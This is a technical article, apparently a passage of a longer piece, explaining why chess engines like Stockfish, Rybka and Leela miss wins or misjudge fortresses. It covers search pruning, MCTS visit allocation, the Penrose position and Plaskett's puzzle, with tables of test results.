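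Later versions solved both, according to OzProblems, the site that hosts Wong's articles, but other short problems were hard for them. A Chess.com forum user posted one by Friedrich Kohnlein, and the OzProblems article adds another, by Wilfried Neef. The table shows the results with a time limit of about an hour, though Stockfish 8 had longer for Siers's problem.

| Problem | Plies | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 10 | Stockfish 15 | Stockfish 16 |
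|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siers, mate in 9 | 17 | unsolved | unsolved | about 20 minutes | not reported |
| Nikitin, mate in 7 | 13 | unsolved | unsolved | 3 minutes | not reported |
| Kohnlein, mate in 5 | 9 | not reported | not reported | unsolved | about 30 minutes |
| Neef, mate in 7 | 13 | not reported | not reported | unsolved | unsolved |

Oddly, Stockfish 15 and 16 both solved Neef's problem in about half an hour with their neural networks switched off. Stockfish uses its evaluation to decide what to prune, so a different evaluation function may have kept it from pruning the right moves.

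Wong attributes the failures to the defensive moves in Siers's and Nikitin's solutions, which are unusual in a mating attack. Late move reductions could explain this, since a king move that threatens nothing would come far down the engine's move list. Null-move pruning may also be a cause in Siers's problem. After 8.Bc5 Black is in zugzwang and would be safe if allowed to pass, and the pawn-ending rule doesn't apply because of the knight. Nobody has traced the exact cause, but OzProblems notes that versions of Stockfish without pruning solve such problems faster than the standard version, which is strong evidence that pruning is responsible.

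These failures would not change the result of a game. Stockfish 8 found a forced win in Siers's position within minutes, and in Nikitin's it almost instantly found a mate one move longer than the problem allows. It failed to find the shortest mate, which matters to people who compose problems.

### Futility pruning

Null-move pruning and late move reductions both search something before they dismiss a move. *Futility pruning* often dismisses one without any search at all. It assumes that when only a few plies remain, a quiet move won't change the evaluation by more than a certain margin. The engine applies this in two ways:

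- If the side to move is ahead of beta by more than the margin, the engine cuts off the position at once.
- If the side to move is so far below alpha that even the margin wouldn't close the gap, the engine skips its quiet moves.

In the 2025 code, Stockfish's margin for the first rule is at most 110 internal units per remaining ply. Roughly 356 units correspond to a 50 per cent chance of winning, which Stockfish displays as 1.00, so the margin is at most about 0.3 per ply on the displayed scale. If a player is 3.00 ahead of beta, the engine can stop searching the position with up to nine plies left. The second rule uses a similar margin.

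Under a related rule, Stockfish stops trying quiet moves after about $(3 + d^2)/2$ moves, where $d$ is the number of plies left. The limit doubles if the player's evaluation has been improving. Without the doubling, the limit is six moves with three plies left and 33 with eight plies left. A typical position has close to 33 legal moves.

The *Comprehensive Guide* puts the accuracy of futility pruning at 94 to 95 per cent, compared with about 99.5 per cent for null-move pruning. Futility pruning is most likely to go wrong when a player gives up material and then needs several quiet moves to justify the sacrifice.

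### Shirov's bishop sacrifice

Alexei Shirov played a famous move of this kind against Veselin Topalov at Linares in 1998. Shirov had Black in this position:

`8/8/4kpp1/3p1b2/p6P/2B5/6P1/6K1 b - - 0 47`

Black is two pawns ahead, but each side has one bishop, and the bishops move on opposite colours. Such endings are often drawn because the defending bishop can block pawns on squares that the other bishop can't attack. Black needs to get the king to e4 before White's king reaches e3, but the black bishop on f5 is in the way.

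Shirov played 47...Bh3, putting the bishop where a pawn could take it. The move clears f5 for Black's king and threatens to take the pawn on g2. According to the game score on TalkChess, Topalov took the bishop with 48.gxh3.

Shirov's king then reached e4 through f5 in time, since White's king had only reached f2. White's bishop took the pawn on f6, but Black pushed the other central pawn to d4 and brought the king through d3 to c4.

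Shirov won after his next move. His king escorts one pawn while the other ties down White's bishop, which can't stop both.

By Shannon's piece values, Black is one point behind after 48.gxh3. An engine that has scored a quieter move such as 47...a3 at around +2 for Black will choose the sacrifice only if it scores higher. Black therefore has to make up about three points, and all of Black's remaining moves in the game are quiet moves, which futility pruning can skip near the end of a search. An engine would also reasonably rank a move that loses a bishop low in its list, where late move reductions apply.

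In Copeland, in *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*, the popular version of the story is that almost any titled player would recognise the move today, while engines "will remain baffled". Copeland does add that results vary with the engine and the depth. Users of a forum thread, TalkChess' *Shirov's Bh3, Houdini solves it*, published detailed tests in December 2016:

| Engine | Tablebases | Nominal depth | Positions examined | Time | Move |
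|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3 December | yes | 67 | 4.2 billion | 3 minutes | 47...a3 |
| Stockfish, 12 December | no | 64, unfinished | 114 billion | almost 7 hours | 47...a3 |
| Stockfish MateFinder | yes | 31 | 31 million | 3 seconds | 47...Bh3 |
| Macfish 8.2 | no | 36 | 45 million | 19 seconds | 47...Bh3 |

MateFinder and Macfish, two modified versions of Stockfish, found the move at about half the standard engine's nominal depth, after examining a tiny fraction as many positions. MateFinder did so in three out of four attempts. Nominal depths are therefore hard to compare between engines, because a search to depth 31 in one can cover lines that a search to depth 67 in another leaves out.

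Contributors disagreed about how much of the problem was the evaluation. Stockfish gave Black a large advantage after 47...a3, although the usual view is that only 47...Bh3 wins. In the long test, its score for 47...a3 rose past +27 without the search finishing, and the tester didn't believe the score. If Stockfish had scored the quieter moves as likely draws, the sacrifice would have needed a much lower score to be chosen. But MateFinder also initially scored a quieter move at nearly two pawns and still found the sacrifice within seconds, so inaccurate evaluation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

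The claim that engines can't find 47...Bh3 was already wrong in 2016, though it fairly described the standard Stockfish of the time. Dated tests with recent versions are hard to find. Stockfish has gained hundreds of Elo points since 2016, but it still prunes heavily, so its higher rating doesn't show whether it now finds the move. A reader can check by running a current engine on the position and noting the version, as well as the time and depth at which it chooses the move.

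The same thread shows why the developers didn't adopt the change. One contributor played 8,192 games between the official Stockfish and a version altered to find moves like this one. The altered version scored 45 per cent, which makes it about 35 Elo points weaker. Stockfish's developers judge changes by their results in test games, and positions like Shirov's come up too rarely to make up for a slower search in other positions.

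### What more time can fix

Most of these errors shrink as the search continues, because the riskiest rules apply only near the end of a line. In the 2025 code, Stockfish uses the first form of futility pruning only when fewer than 14 plies remain, and the second only when fewer than 12 remain after any reduction. According to comments in the code, such limits are important for finding checkmates.

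Suppose the key move comes after eight plies. At a nominal depth of 20, 12 plies remain when the engine reaches that move, so the first rule can still cut off the position. At a nominal depth of 30, 22 plies remain and the rule no longer applies. If the tree grows by a factor of 1.5 per ply, as the developers report, searching to depth 30 takes about 58 times as long as searching to depth 20.

Late move reductions have no such limit, but a reduced search still gets deeper as the nominal depth increases, and so does the null-move test search. With 60 plies left instead of 30, Stockfish's test search gets 29 to 35 plies instead of 9 to 15, and it finds threats that it missed before. In zugzwang, though, a deeper test search only confirms the wrong answer, so an engine without verification or a similar safeguard can miss the zugzwang however long it runs.

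Verification may not be enough if the reductions are too large. In 2014 Stockfish's null-move reduction grew by a ply for every pawn of advantage, without a cap. Blass predicted that even at depth 1,000 the engine wouldn't find 1.h3 in his position, where Black is ahead by almost a full set of pieces. The 2025 code limits this part of the reduction to six plies.

An analyst who suspects that an engine has missed a move can play it on the board instead of waiting for the engine to find it. The engine then searches from the new position, where it can no longer discard that move. When Wong played the first four moves of Siers's solution this way, Stockfish 8 found the other five.

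## Fortresses: drawn positions that engines score as won

More time corrects most pruning errors, but it doesn't help in a *fortress*, a defensive set-up that the side with more material cannot break. Suppose White is a rook ahead but has no way through. White is still a rook ahead in every position 10, 20 or 40 plies later, so the evaluation function scores them all at about +5. Minimax chooses among these scores, so it also returns about +5 at any practical depth. The error is in the evaluation rather than the search, because the evaluation function gives the extra rook full value even though White can't use it to win.

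### The Penrose position

In March 2017 the Penrose Institute, newly founded by the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose, published what became the best-known example. White is to move, and capital letters stand for White's pieces:

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  p  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6  k  p  P  .  .  .  .  .
5  q  r  p  .  b  .  .  .
4  r  p  P  .  .  b  .  .
3  p  P  .  .  .  .  b  .
2  P  .  .  .  K  .  .  .
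1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

In FEN this is `8/p7/kpP5/qrp1b3/rpP2b2/pP4b1/P3K3/8 w - - 0 1`.

Black has an extra queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, worth 29 points by Shannon's values. But Black's own pieces hem in the queen and both rooks. None of the black pawns can advance or capture. The only empty square next to Black's king is b7, which White's pawn on c6 guards. That leaves the three bishops, which all move on dark squares.

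White's four pawns stand on light squares, so the dark-squared bishops can't take them. Nor can they check White's king while it stays on light squares. The king can move diagonally from one light square to another, and no bishop can occupy or guard those squares. White therefore always has a safe move and can't fall into zugzwang.

White can still lose by trying to win. If White takes the rook on a4, Black's queen recaptures and is free. If White pushes the pawn from c6, Black's king can escape through b7. White cannot force a win, because Black can keep a bishop guarding c7 and take the pawn if it advances.

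### What engines score

ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that the engine Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead. Houdini 5.01, a stronger engine, put Black 24.91 pawns ahead after searching to 34 plies. The fifty-move draw was 100 plies away, so Houdini would have had to search 66 plies deeper to reach it. Even if each extra ply multiplied the search time by only 1.5, that would take about 400 billion times as long. ChessBase expected engines to keep moving Black's bishops and scoring the position as won for Black until the draw was close.

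*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes how a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, scored several variants of the position. All the variants in the table are draws, and Black's material lead is calculated using Shannon's piece values.

| Black's pieces, compared with the original | Black's lead | Stockfish's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two bishops | 26 | wrong |
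| One bishop | 23 | draw |
| One bishop, three more pawns | 26 | draw |
| One bishop, four more pawns | 27 | wrong |
| Two bishops, a rook in place of the queen | 22 | wrong |
| One bishop, a rook in place of the queen | 19 | draw |

Zahavy and colleagues suggest that engines go wrong once the material lead passes some threshold. Their results don't fit this well, because Stockfish was right about a lead of 26 with one bishop and wrong about a lead of 22 with two bishops.

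The number of free bishops is a better guide, probably because of repetition. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, and engines generally score repeated positions in their search as draws. The 26 empty dark squares allow 26 arrangements of one bishop, 325 of two and 2,600 of three. Black soon runs out of new positions with one bishop, but can easily avoid repetition for fifty moves with three. Extra pawns also delay repetition, since no earlier position can recur after a pawn moves. This may be why the fourth extra pawn made a difference.

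ChessBase saw the same pattern in Fritz 13, which found the draw within seconds when Black had one bishop but not in a reasonable time when Black had two. In another of Penrose's positions, Stockfish had less trouble when the researchers gave Black an extra rook that couldn't move.

Material still determines which side the engine favours. When Zahavy and colleagues added enough light-squared bishops for White to put White ahead in material, Stockfish scored the position as winning for White, although neither side could make progress.

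Engines with large neural networks also have trouble with the Penrose position. Zahavy and colleagues gave it to a version of AlphaZero trained on a reduced budget. Its network alone wrongly predicted that White would win, and after a search the engine wrongly predicted that White would lose. The policy prior gave the losing moves the same probability as the drawing ones.

Leela has similar difficulties. According to Zahavy and colleagues, the Icelandic grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several of its networks on fortresses in 2021. Even the best one did not solve them all with a million visits per position. In some cases it found the right move but still scored the position wrongly.

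*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a fortress in which a network called CF-240M found the only drawing move and correctly scored the position as drawn. This single example was chosen to illustrate the network's abilities, so it doesn't show how often the network succeeds.

The most extreme scores come from positions that cannot arise in a game. *Positions that break Stockfish*, a blog post by the Chess.com user bensonbeagle, includes a position in which White has a queen and 12 bishops. Stockfish repeatedly reported a forced mate in six or seven moves, although Black's king can avoid mate forever. The position is illegal because a player can have at most ten bishops, two original and eight promoted. The false mate may come from code that assumes a legal position, so it is weak evidence about ordinary fortresses.

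### Penrose's claim about human understanding

The Penrose Institute presented its puzzle as evidence about the human mind. It said that an average player should see that White can draw, while a chess computer would score the position as a win for Black. James Tagg, the institute's co-founder, said that the chess engine Fritz had made three-quarters of a billion calculations, searched 20 moves ahead and got the answer wrong. The institute asked people to send in solutions and hoped to scan the brains of those who solved the puzzle fastest.

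Penrose told The Telegraph that a chess computer "just assumes a black win" because of the number of pieces (Crew, 2017). He also said the human mind can do things that even the most powerful supercomputer cannot. The Chess.com article *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* links the puzzle to his suggestion that the brain works like a quantum computer and can solve problems that ordinary computers can't.

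Penrose was right about the engines' scores. In an explanation quoted by Futility Closet (2020), he wrote that human players understand the position and "don't need to calculate" it. An alpha-beta engine has no comparable way to notice that nothing can change. The position would support a claim about the limits of computers only if every possible program misjudged it, but Penrose's evidence concerned chess engines on sale in 2017.

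The institute also claimed that the three bishops make the search grow beyond all the computing power on Earth. That is true only of a search that treats each sequence of moves separately. The bishops have 2,600 possible arrangements, and White's king can use 23 light squares, which makes about 60,000 combinations. A simple program could check them all and confirm that White always has a safe king move and that Black can only move bishops. A program could also carry out the shorter argument about light squares, since it too is a series of checks.

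Zahavy and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their experiments. They wrote that such puzzles pose "no fundamental or incomputable problem" and that AlphaZero's difficulties came from unfamiliar positions and too little exploration. AlphaZero scored the Penrose position correctly once it had practised on positions of this kind.

ChessBase objected that the test wasn't hard enough. An engine playing White would score its position as hopeless but still draw easily, because it only has to keep moving its king. The institute had also said that White could trick Black into losing. ChessBase found a line in which White promotes the c-pawn, but it works only if Black helps by moving the bishops out of the way.

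*On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* (Friedel, 2017) describes a similar case from 1979. The program Chess 4.8 had only a pawn against the queen of the Scottish master David Levy. It scored its position as lost but defended perfectly and drew.

### When the wrong score changes the move

An engine can't rely on luck like this when it has to build the fortress itself. Friedel, who wrote both ChessBase articles, offered a harder test that he had first published in a computer magazine in 1992. Zahavy and colleagues include the position in their own test set and attribute it to William Rudolph:

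`3B4/1r2p3/r2p1p2/bkp1P1p1/1p1P1PPp/p1P4P/PPB1K3/8 w - - 0 1`

Fritz and similar engines score White as about eight pawns behind. White can draw only by giving up a bishop with 1.Ba4+. After Black's king takes the bishop, White advances five pawns in turn, the first four with check. White's eight pawns then form an unbroken chain from a2 up to e6 and down to h3. Black's pawns stand directly in front of White's, so Black's rooks have no open file. All of White's pawns are on light squares, where Black's dark-squared bishop can't attack them.

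An engine that doesn't score the final position as a draw is unlikely to sacrifice the bishop, because doing so puts it further behind in material. Friedel wrote that engines playing White chose another plan and lost.

The stronger side can make the opposite mistake and throw away a win. In 1970 László Hazai had a losing position with Black against Arshak Petrosian, so he offered his queen:

`2k5/2p5/1q1p4/pPpPp1pp/N1P1Pp2/P4PbP/KQ4P1/8 w - - 0 1`

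Petrosian took it with the knight. Black recaptured with the c-pawn, which closed the last way in on that side of the board. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) gives the continuation 2.h4 gxh4 3.Qd2 h3! 4.gxh3 h4. White has a queen against a bishop but can't get past the pawns.

White should not have captured the black queen. The winning plan is to bring the king to a4 and the knight around to b3, where they attack the pawn on a5. Guid and Bratko take this plan from the endgame author Mark Dvoretsky. They report that every leading program of the time captured the queen, and in 2021 Copeland wrote that engines would still do so.

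### Detecting a fortress

Guid and Bratko looked for a way to recognise a fortress from the engine's scores. In a won position, a deeper search usually finds more progress, such as another captured pawn or a passed pawn closer to promotion, so the score should rise. In a fortress, a deeper search finds no progress, so the score stays the same.

In a test on the final position of the Hazai example, the engine Rybka's score stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns in White's favour at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. Several moves may also get the same score, since none of them achieves anything. In a simpler fortress, Rybka's five best moves had almost identical scores from 9 plies onward.

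The main test in Guid and Bratko's "Detecting Fortresses in Chess" used 12 positions that Dvoretsky had identified as fortresses. Rybka and Houdini analysed each one at depths from 2 to 20 plies, and in every case the score levelled off. Houdini's scores fluctuated slightly, but much less than they would in a position where one side was making progress. This is good evidence that fortresses produce flat scores. But all 12 positions were fortresses, so the test can't show how often won positions also produce flat scores.

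Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue, had a similar idea. He argued that there is no win if several of the best moves have exactly the same score and that score remains stable. He told Friedel that he had suggested this several years earlier to Murray Campbell, a colleague on Deep Blue. Illescas thought that programmers had left it out because fortresses were too rare to interest them, or because they were lazy.

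Illescas also sent a challenge for humans and engines, in which White has to find a draw:

`1r6/1n1R1b2/8/1p1p3k/pPpPp1p1/2P1P3/P2K1PP1/8 w - - 0 1`

White's rook can take either the bishop on f7 or the knight on b7. It should take the knight, because Black's bishop can't get past its own pawns. If Black recaptures with 1...Rxb7, White closes the position with 2.g3 and brings the king to g2, where it guards the h-file, the only open route for Black's rook. Black then has an extra rook and bishop against White's one extra pawn, but can't make progress.

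Black's best reply is 1...Rf8, which heads for the h-file at once. White answers

2.g3 Kg6 3.Rb6+ Kg7 4.Rh6! Kxh6 5.Ke2 Kg5 6.Kf1 Rh8 7.Kg2

White gives up the rook on h6 to gain the time the king needs to reach g2.

Readers tried the position on their own engines and posted mixed results under the article. One reported that Stockfish on a phone put Black 3.5 pawns ahead at the start. Another reported that the engine Chiron 2 chose 1.Rxb7 immediately and scored it as 0.00 up to depth 42. In Chiron's main line Black recaptured on b7, so the line didn't include the harder defence.

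### False alarms

An engine's score can stay flat even when a position isn't a fortress. Guid and Bratko give an example in which White appears to have no way through, and the scores of Rybka's best moves stay practically the same up to 20 plies. But White can win by giving up two of its last three pawns, starting with 1.g4 fxg4 2.f5. Rybka didn't choose 1.g4 even at a depth of 30 plies.

Alpha-beta search is part of the problem, because its cut-offs normally leave only the best move found with an exact score. When Guid and Bratko set Rybka to calculate an exact score for every move, 1.g4 became its first choice at 17 plies, though the move's score had begun to rise at much lower depths. They therefore suggest that when the best move's score stops rising, the engine should analyse all the others and look for one whose score is still going up. Searching every move to 12 plies took their computer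 less than ten seconds in this position, but they note that such a full search is often too slow for tournament play.

Another of their examples is a basic win, king and rook against a lone king. A 2006 version of Rybka scored every winning position in this ending at 4.92 whenever it searched at least four plies, so the flat-score test would classify them all as fortresses. Rybka also played the ending badly because the constant score didn't show which moves brought checkmate closer. In 100 games that Guid and Bratko started from positions where checkmate takes 16 moves, it failed to win 19 with a 10-ply search and no tablebases. With a two-ply search, which gave varying scores, it won every game from randomly chosen positions. Later versions of Rybka no longer had this problem.

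People sometimes mistake a winnable position for a fortress. A reader of Friedel's article posted a 1981 composition by Paul Lamford that looks completely blocked, although White can win. Another reader thought he had found the solution, then discovered a defence that refuted it. A third pointed out that most people would call both this position and Illescas's challenge draws, while an engine would score both as wins, so each would be right about one of them. He guessed that real fortresses are much rarer than positions that only look like one, in which case the engines' mistake is less harmful. Nobody in the discussion had figures for this.

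Illescas misjudged an earlier version of his own challenge. When he composed it in 2006, he thought that taking the knight drew, but he later found that Black could reply by moving the rook to f8 and eventually get it to h1, leaving White worse. The final version has the same locked pawns in the centre, but Black no longer has a pawn on g7, and White's rook, White's a-pawn and Black's king each stand one square away from where they were. A rule that locked pawns mean a draw would have given the same answer for both versions.

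Detection also takes time away from search. Quality Chess' *Chasing the unachievable* explains that testing every position for a fortress slows an engine down, so it needs a rule for when to run the test. A sophisticated rule takes time itself, while a crude one either misses many fortresses or runs the test too often. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, did only slightly better than Stockfish 15 on Zahavy and colleagues' set of fortress positions, with 58 per cent correct against 57.

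Guid and Bratko think their method is more useful in correspondence chess, where players may have days for a move and can use engines. A player who notices that a large advantage has stopped growing can look for another plan before making an exchange that can't be undone.

### Nakamura against Rybka, 2008

Human players can create closed positions on purpose. Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, recalls watching masters get draws this way against engines on the Internet Chess Club, an online playing site. The engines couldn't learn from earlier games, so a method that worked once could work again.

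In 2008 Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine at the time, in a game where each side had three minutes for the whole game. Rybka had White and opened with the Grob, 1.g4, a weak first move that Nakamura did not try to punish. He let Rybka gain space by advancing its pawns until the pawns blocked the board.

Nakamura then offered two *exchange sacrifices*, in which a player gives up a rook for a bishop or knight. Rybka accepted both and gained 4 points by Shannon's values, 2 from each. But a rook needs open lines, and there were none, so Rybka had no way to use its extra material.

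Rybka's wrong score became dangerous as the fifty-move draw approached. Suppose Rybka was 4 points ahead and searched 20 plies, or 10 moves by each side. For the first 40 moves of the count, the draw was beyond its search and its score stayed near +4. After that, every line without a capture or pawn move ended in a draw and scored 0. A pawn move that lost the pawn restarted the count and scored about +3. An engine that chooses the highest score would give up the pawn, even though the position was really a draw and opening it gave Nakamura a way to attack.

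This resembles the negative horizon effect, except that the program in Berliner's bishop example was delaying a real loss, while Rybka gave up a pawn to postpone a draw it should have accepted.

Copeland calls the pawn move a serious mistake but doesn't blame it for the whole defeat. Rybka was very short of time by then and missed a fortress that would have saved it. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and gave checkmate on move 271. The Chess.com blogger michechess89 gives the same opening, length and time limit in *Nakamura CRUSHES Rybka in 271 Moves (+ Video)*. With three minutes for 271 moves, each player had less than 0.7 seconds per move on average, so the game is poor evidence of how Rybka would have played with more time.

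Such successes became less common as engines improved. Zahavy and colleagues mention that Nakamura later used similar tactics against Mittens, a chess program on Chess.com, but drew the game.

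## How a neural engine can leave the winning move unexplored

Leela Chess Zero can miss a win even though it doesn't use null-move pruning or late move reductions, and doesn't use heuristics to discard legal moves. Its search gives most visits to moves that already look good, so a winning move that looks bad at first may get too few visits for the search to reach the point where the win appears.

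### One round of the search

Each round of MCTS follows promising moves to a new position, evaluates that position with the network and updates the averages along the path. The network's values run from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The search picks both sides' moves by the same rule, reversing the sign of the values for the opponent's moves. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

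Averaging makes MCTS slower than alpha-beta search to lower a move's value when it finds a strong reply. Suppose a move has an average of +0.20 after nine visits, and the tenth visit finds a reply that leads to a position worth −0.30. The new average is (9 × 0.20 − 0.30) / 10 = +0.15. An alpha-beta search would lower the move's value to −0.30 at once, because it assumes that the opponent will choose that reply. In MCTS the average gets close to −0.30 only after many more visits to the same reply.

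### How the search divides its visits

The rule for selecting moves is called PUCT, short for "polynomial upper confidence tree". In the form that Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, give for AlphaZero, the search picks the move with the largest value of

$$Q + C\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is its policy prior, $n$ is the number of visits it has had, and $N$ is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant $C$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move gets more visits.

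Suppose $C$ is 2 and we consider only two moves, with priors of 0.158 and 0.074, where the second move's average value always stays 0.05 below the first's. Each visit goes to the move with the higher total of average value and bonus, so the two totals stay almost equal. After 10,000 visits, the first move has had nearly all of them and its bonus has fallen to 0.003. The second move's bonus must then be about 0.053 to make up the difference in value. Since $2 \times 0.074 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 14.8$, the second move has had about 14.8 / 0.053, or 280, visits.

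| Total visits | Visits to the second move | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 280 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,900 | 0.29% |

A search that is a hundred times longer gives the second move only ten times as many visits, so the move's share of visits falls even though the number keeps rising. If the two moves had equal average values, the second would keep about a third of the visits however long the search ran. The small gap in value therefore soon matters much more than the difference in priors.

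Doubling $C$ would roughly double the second move's visits in the longer searches, but the engine would search the line that looks best less deeply. In AlphaZero, $C$ grows slowly with the number of visits, which slows the fall in the second move's share of visits but doesn't stop it.

The example assumes that the gap in value never changes, but in an ordinary position it does. A few visits to a good move usually reveal a strong continuation, which raises the move's average value, so the search visits it more. This process can fail when the move begins a long combination that looks bad until the very end.

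### Plaskett's puzzle

The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created such a position around 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. He found the answer during a break in the park. White is to move and win:

`8/3P3k/n2K3p/2p3n1/1b4N1/2p1p1P1/8/3B4 w - - 0 1`

White is five points behind by Shannon's piece values but has a pawn on d7, one step from becoming a queen. Promoting it immediately fails to 1...Nf7+, which attacks the king and the new queen together. The intended solution begins

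1.Nf6+ Kg7 2.Nh5+ Kg6 3.Bc2+ Kxh5 4.d8=Q Nf7+ 5.Ke6 Nxd8+ 6.Kf5

White has now given up the knight and the new queen, leaving only a king, a bishop and a pawn. Black is nine points ahead. But Black's king on h5 can't move, so a bishop check is mate unless Black can block it or capture the bishop. White's bishop zigzags across the board, threatening mate on one square after another. Black twice promotes a pawn to a knight instead of a queen, because only a knight guards the square the bishop needs. The mate takes up to 15 moves, or 29 plies.

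Van Breukelen overlooked that Black can escape the mate by playing 4...Kg4 instead of 4...Nf7+, though White is still winning. Moving the black knight from g5 to h8 in the starting position corrects the oversight.

Maharaj and colleagues gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and to a version of Leela from the same period, running each test five times and averaging the results. At a nominal depth of 30, Stockfish put White 3.62 pawns behind in the original puzzle and preferred 1.Nxe3, which takes a pawn. The winning move, 1.Nf6+, wasn't among its top five. At depth 39, Stockfish ranked 1.Nf6+ first at +5.44 and 1.Nxe3 second at −3.98. In the corrected puzzle, it found the forced mate at a depth of around 40.

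To find the mate, Stockfish needed a nominal depth about 11 plies greater than the mate's length. Maharaj and colleagues attribute this to late move reductions, which make the engine search moves near the end of its move list less deeply. The sacrifice 3.Bc2+ probably comes near the end of the list because it leaves White with less material than the alternatives.

Null-move pruning may add to the delay. In the TalkChess thread *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes*, MikeGL quotes a tester who noticed a lot of zugzwang in the solution and found that Komodo and McCain both did better with null-move pruning switched off. These are informal tests of other engines, so they only suggest that null-move pruning also slowed Stockfish.

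### Why Leela missed the mate

Leela searched 60 million positions in the corrected puzzle without finding the mate. The table shows the results at the end of the search for its five highest-scoring moves and for 1.Nxe3.

| Move | Policy prior | Share of visits | Score in pawns | Predicted moves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.d8=R | 3.1% | 0.53% | −4.67 | 74 |
| 1.Kc6 | 7.2% | 2.39% | −5.02 | 79 |
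| 1.d8=Q | 13.3% | 1.27% | −5.44 | 74 |
| 1.Nf6+ (wins) | 7.4% | 0.36% | −5.61 | 64 |
| 1.Bc2+ | 9.2% | 1.07% | −6.46 | 81 |
| 1.Nxe3 | 15.8% | 92.35% | −8.88 | 96 |

The priors are only a small part of the explanation. Leela's prior for 1.Nf6+ was about half its prior for 1.Nxe3, but it visited 1.Nf6+ only about once for every 250 visits to 1.Nxe3. Its prior for 1.Nxe3 was also reasonable, since Stockfish rated that move second even after finding the mate.

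The PUCT rule by itself doesn't explain how the visits were split either. By the end, 1.Nf6+ had a better score than 1.Nxe3 and far fewer visits, so both terms of the formula were higher for it. Maharaj and colleagues point to a network output that predicts how many moves are left in the game. When every move seems to lose, Leela favours the one that should prolong the game most. The network predicted 96 more moves after 1.Nxe3 and 64 after 1.Nf6+, so Leela spent nearly all its search on 1.Nxe3, although White could win with 1.Nf6+.

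The roughly 216,000 visits that went to 1.Nf6+ weren't enough to find the mate. In Leela's main line, White starts correctly with 1.Nf6+ Kg7 2.Nh5+ Kg6 but then promotes the pawn to a knight instead of giving up the bishop on c2. The search divides its visits by the same rule at every move, so the correct third move could get only a share of an already small number. The sacrifice also gets no credit until the search finds the whole mate, because White is far behind in material along the way.

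When the researchers played 1.Nf6+ on the board themselves, Leela found the mate after searching about 5.5 million positions, roughly 25 times as many as the move received in the full search. If visits to a neglected move grow with the square root of the total, as in the two-move example, Leela would have had to search about 650 times longer, or some 39 billion positions, to reach that number without help. This estimate is rough because Leela's scores would change during such a long search and its preference for longer games doesn't follow the simple formula.

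### A fair comparison of the two engines

After being given the first move, Stockfish needed to search around 500 million positions to find the mate, about 90 times as many as Leela. Maharaj and colleagues take this as a sign of Leela's strength once its search is on the right line. But Leela's large network takes much longer to evaluate each position.

Stockfish and Leela run on different kinds of processor, so the researchers compared them using their speeds in a final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in March 2021. Stockfish searched about 150 million positions a second and Leela about 140,000. The next table uses those speeds to convert the results into time.

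| Task | Stockfish 14 | Time | Leela | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole puzzle | 1.9 billion positions, solved | 13 seconds | 60 million positions, unsolved | 7 minutes |
| After 1.Nf6+ | 500 million positions, solved | 3 seconds | 5.5 million positions, solved | 39 seconds |

By this measure Leela had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish for the whole puzzle, so weak hardware doesn't explain its failure. Stockfish was also about 12 times faster after 1.Nf6+, although Leela searched fewer positions.

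One composed puzzle can't show which engine is better at puzzles in general. Van Breukelen designed this one to be hard to solve, with a first move that looks pointless and sacrifices whose benefit appears only at the end. Maharaj and colleagues recommend testing engines on a large collection of composed puzzles, and they present Stockfish's advantage as a hypothesis to test this way.

Small differences in the set-up matter too. In *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes*, a user reports that in February 2020 an engine based on Stockfish searched 109 billion positions before announcing a forced mate in 52 in the original puzzle. That is more than 50 times the figure for Stockfish 14, but the engine had a harder task, because 4...Kg4 makes the mate much longer in the original version.

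Since these tests, Stockfish has reached version 19, and Leela has new networks with different priors and values. A network that gave 1.Nf6+ a slightly higher value after the first few visits might lead the search to a different result.

### Search traps

Long before Leela, researchers had noticed that methods of this kind did well in Go and badly in chess. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) suggested that this was because chess has many *search traps*, positions reached by one bad move in which the opponent has a short forced win. In a level-5 trap, for example, the win takes five plies. A full minimax search finds it by looking six plies ahead, one for the bad move and five for the win.

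The researchers tested UCT, an older relative of PUCT that has no neural network. UCT tries every move once before it repeats any, and it evaluates a new position by playing random moves until the game ends. The researchers let it search about as many positions as minimax needed to find each trap. They then compared its value for the move into the trap, which should be −1, with its value for the move it rated highest.

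| Trap | UCT's best move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT gave a losing move almost the same value as the move it rated best. Each row comes from a single position, but a second experiment supports the result. The researchers started the search inside the trap, so that every visit went there, and let UCT search ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT soon rated the level-3 trap as lost. Its value for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15, and it found the level-7 win in only some runs. In the level-5 trap, it spent about 70 per cent of its time searching positions more than five plies deep, past the point where the game should have been over.

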